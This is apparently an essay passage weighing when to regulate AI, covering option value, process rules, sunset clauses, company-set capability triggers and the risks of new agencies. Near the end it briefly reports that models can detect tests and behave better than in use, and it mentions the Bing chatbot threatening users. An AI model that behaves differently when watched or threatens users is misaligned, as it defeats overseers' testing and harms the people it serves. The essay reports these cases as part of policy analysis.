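Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues from option value. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he reasons that the benefits of a new rule, like those of an investment, must justify the loss of flexibility. He adds that AI is far from unregulated, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and similar documents already bear on it, along with consumer protection and discrimination law.

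This is a good argument for ordinary uses of AI, where existing law applies and a bad product can be withdrawn. It works less well where regulators can lose the chance to act by waiting. If a government waits to see whether an open model is dangerous, any rule it then passes will not affect that model. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for the gravest risks, but detecting a danger early usually requires reporting and testing that have been set up beforehand.

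### The case for early binding rules

Supporters of early binding rules point to harms that no later rule could repair. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a rule meant to prevent it. If the rule would certainly work, it is worth having when the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1%. If it would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, the chance has to be above 1%. The dispute is therefore as much about whether a rule would work as about how likely a catastrophe is. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would help much, because research would continue elsewhere, and they point out that advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes. Their example of an early rule that misfired is the 1992 law on home taping, which Congress passed just before personal computers made most of it irrelevant.

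In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about process, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing limits, but is a reason to pass process rules at once because these produce the evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one.

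They are also suspicious of calls to wait for proof, because the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such calls to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, though it doesn't show that AI companies are hiding comparable harm. Much of their programme overlaps with Winter and Bullock's, so people who disagree about licensing could support the same first steps.

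### Sunset clauses, triggers and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In principle this helps remove mistaken policies, because many of them remain only because nobody reviews them. The American record is mixed. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers, and at the first deadline it made 14 of them permanent. In 1957 it limited the liability of nuclear operators for ten years, and it has renewed the arrangement repeatedly, most recently until 2065. But the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapsed after ten years because its supporters no longer had the votes to renew it.

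Security agencies and nuclear operators could lobby for renewal at every deadline, much as ethanol producers have done at every review of biofuel volumes. A sunset clause seems most likely to end a policy that nobody's income depends on, whether or not the policy is sound. These are three well-known cases, so the pattern may not be general. A sunset clause can also be too long to help much. The proposed ban on state AI laws would have expired only after ten years, or five in its final version, which is a long time in AI.

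A staged trigger brings a rule into force only when a specified condition is met. AI companies have tried this themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues record some results from early 2025. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February it reported a substantial probability that its next model would need them. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could provide that level of help. Google and OpenAI also gave early warnings that spring.

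These triggers worked in the sense that companies noticed an approaching danger and at least one of them acted. But the warning came about three months ahead, which is enough time for a company to switch on safeguards it has already built and far too little for a government that still has to hire people to test the model. The companies also set the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy.

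A mandatory review is weaker than either device, because officials can complete it and change nothing. Reviews have worked best when the people who wanted a correction had evidence and a seat on the committee, as the biologists did with the recombinant DNA rules.

### What keeping options open can cost

Postponing a rule leaves the decision to companies, which keep releasing models and putting them into schools, offices and public services. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that in secondary education it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots even after they prove harmful. Evidence can also be lost. No one had required Microsoft to publish a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues note that the company fixed the problem without doing so.

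Both sides of this argument cite the early internet. Winter and Bullock think the American government's hands-off approach holds up fairly well in hindsight. Bommasani and colleagues point to early technical decisions that persisted even as their risks emerged. Both can be right, since a government may do well to leave a new industry alone and still regret that nobody thought about security when it would have been easier to build in.

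A new agency can also become permanent. Bullock (2026) accepts that a government given new powers may use them where they are not needed, and says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse them. In their essay, he and Winter rely on elected politicians to restrain the agencies. American agencies often end, but their programmes can outlive them, as the breeder reactor programme outlived the Atomic Energy Commission. An agency may also lack the independence it needs. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build a lasting expert staff.

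A more serious danger is that controls will entrench whoever holds power, and recent events support this concern. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Winter and Bullock observe that a government might need these same powers in a real emergency. As a partial safeguard, they suggest a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They also prefer powers that are hard to abuse, since an agency that is very good at testing models is less of a threat to its citizens than one that can shut a company down.

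The hardest problem may be knowing when to use the capacity once it exists. Bullock admits that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate as a matter of national security. Tests may not settle the question, since Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect tests and may then behave better than in use. A threshold written in advance can go out of date, as SB 1047's did within months. A government could reduce the problem by setting several kinds of trigger, such as a test result, a serious incident and a whistleblower's report confirmed by inspectors, and by requiring a public decision within, say, 30 days of any of them. Officials could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to give their reasons, and others could later check whether those reasons were true.
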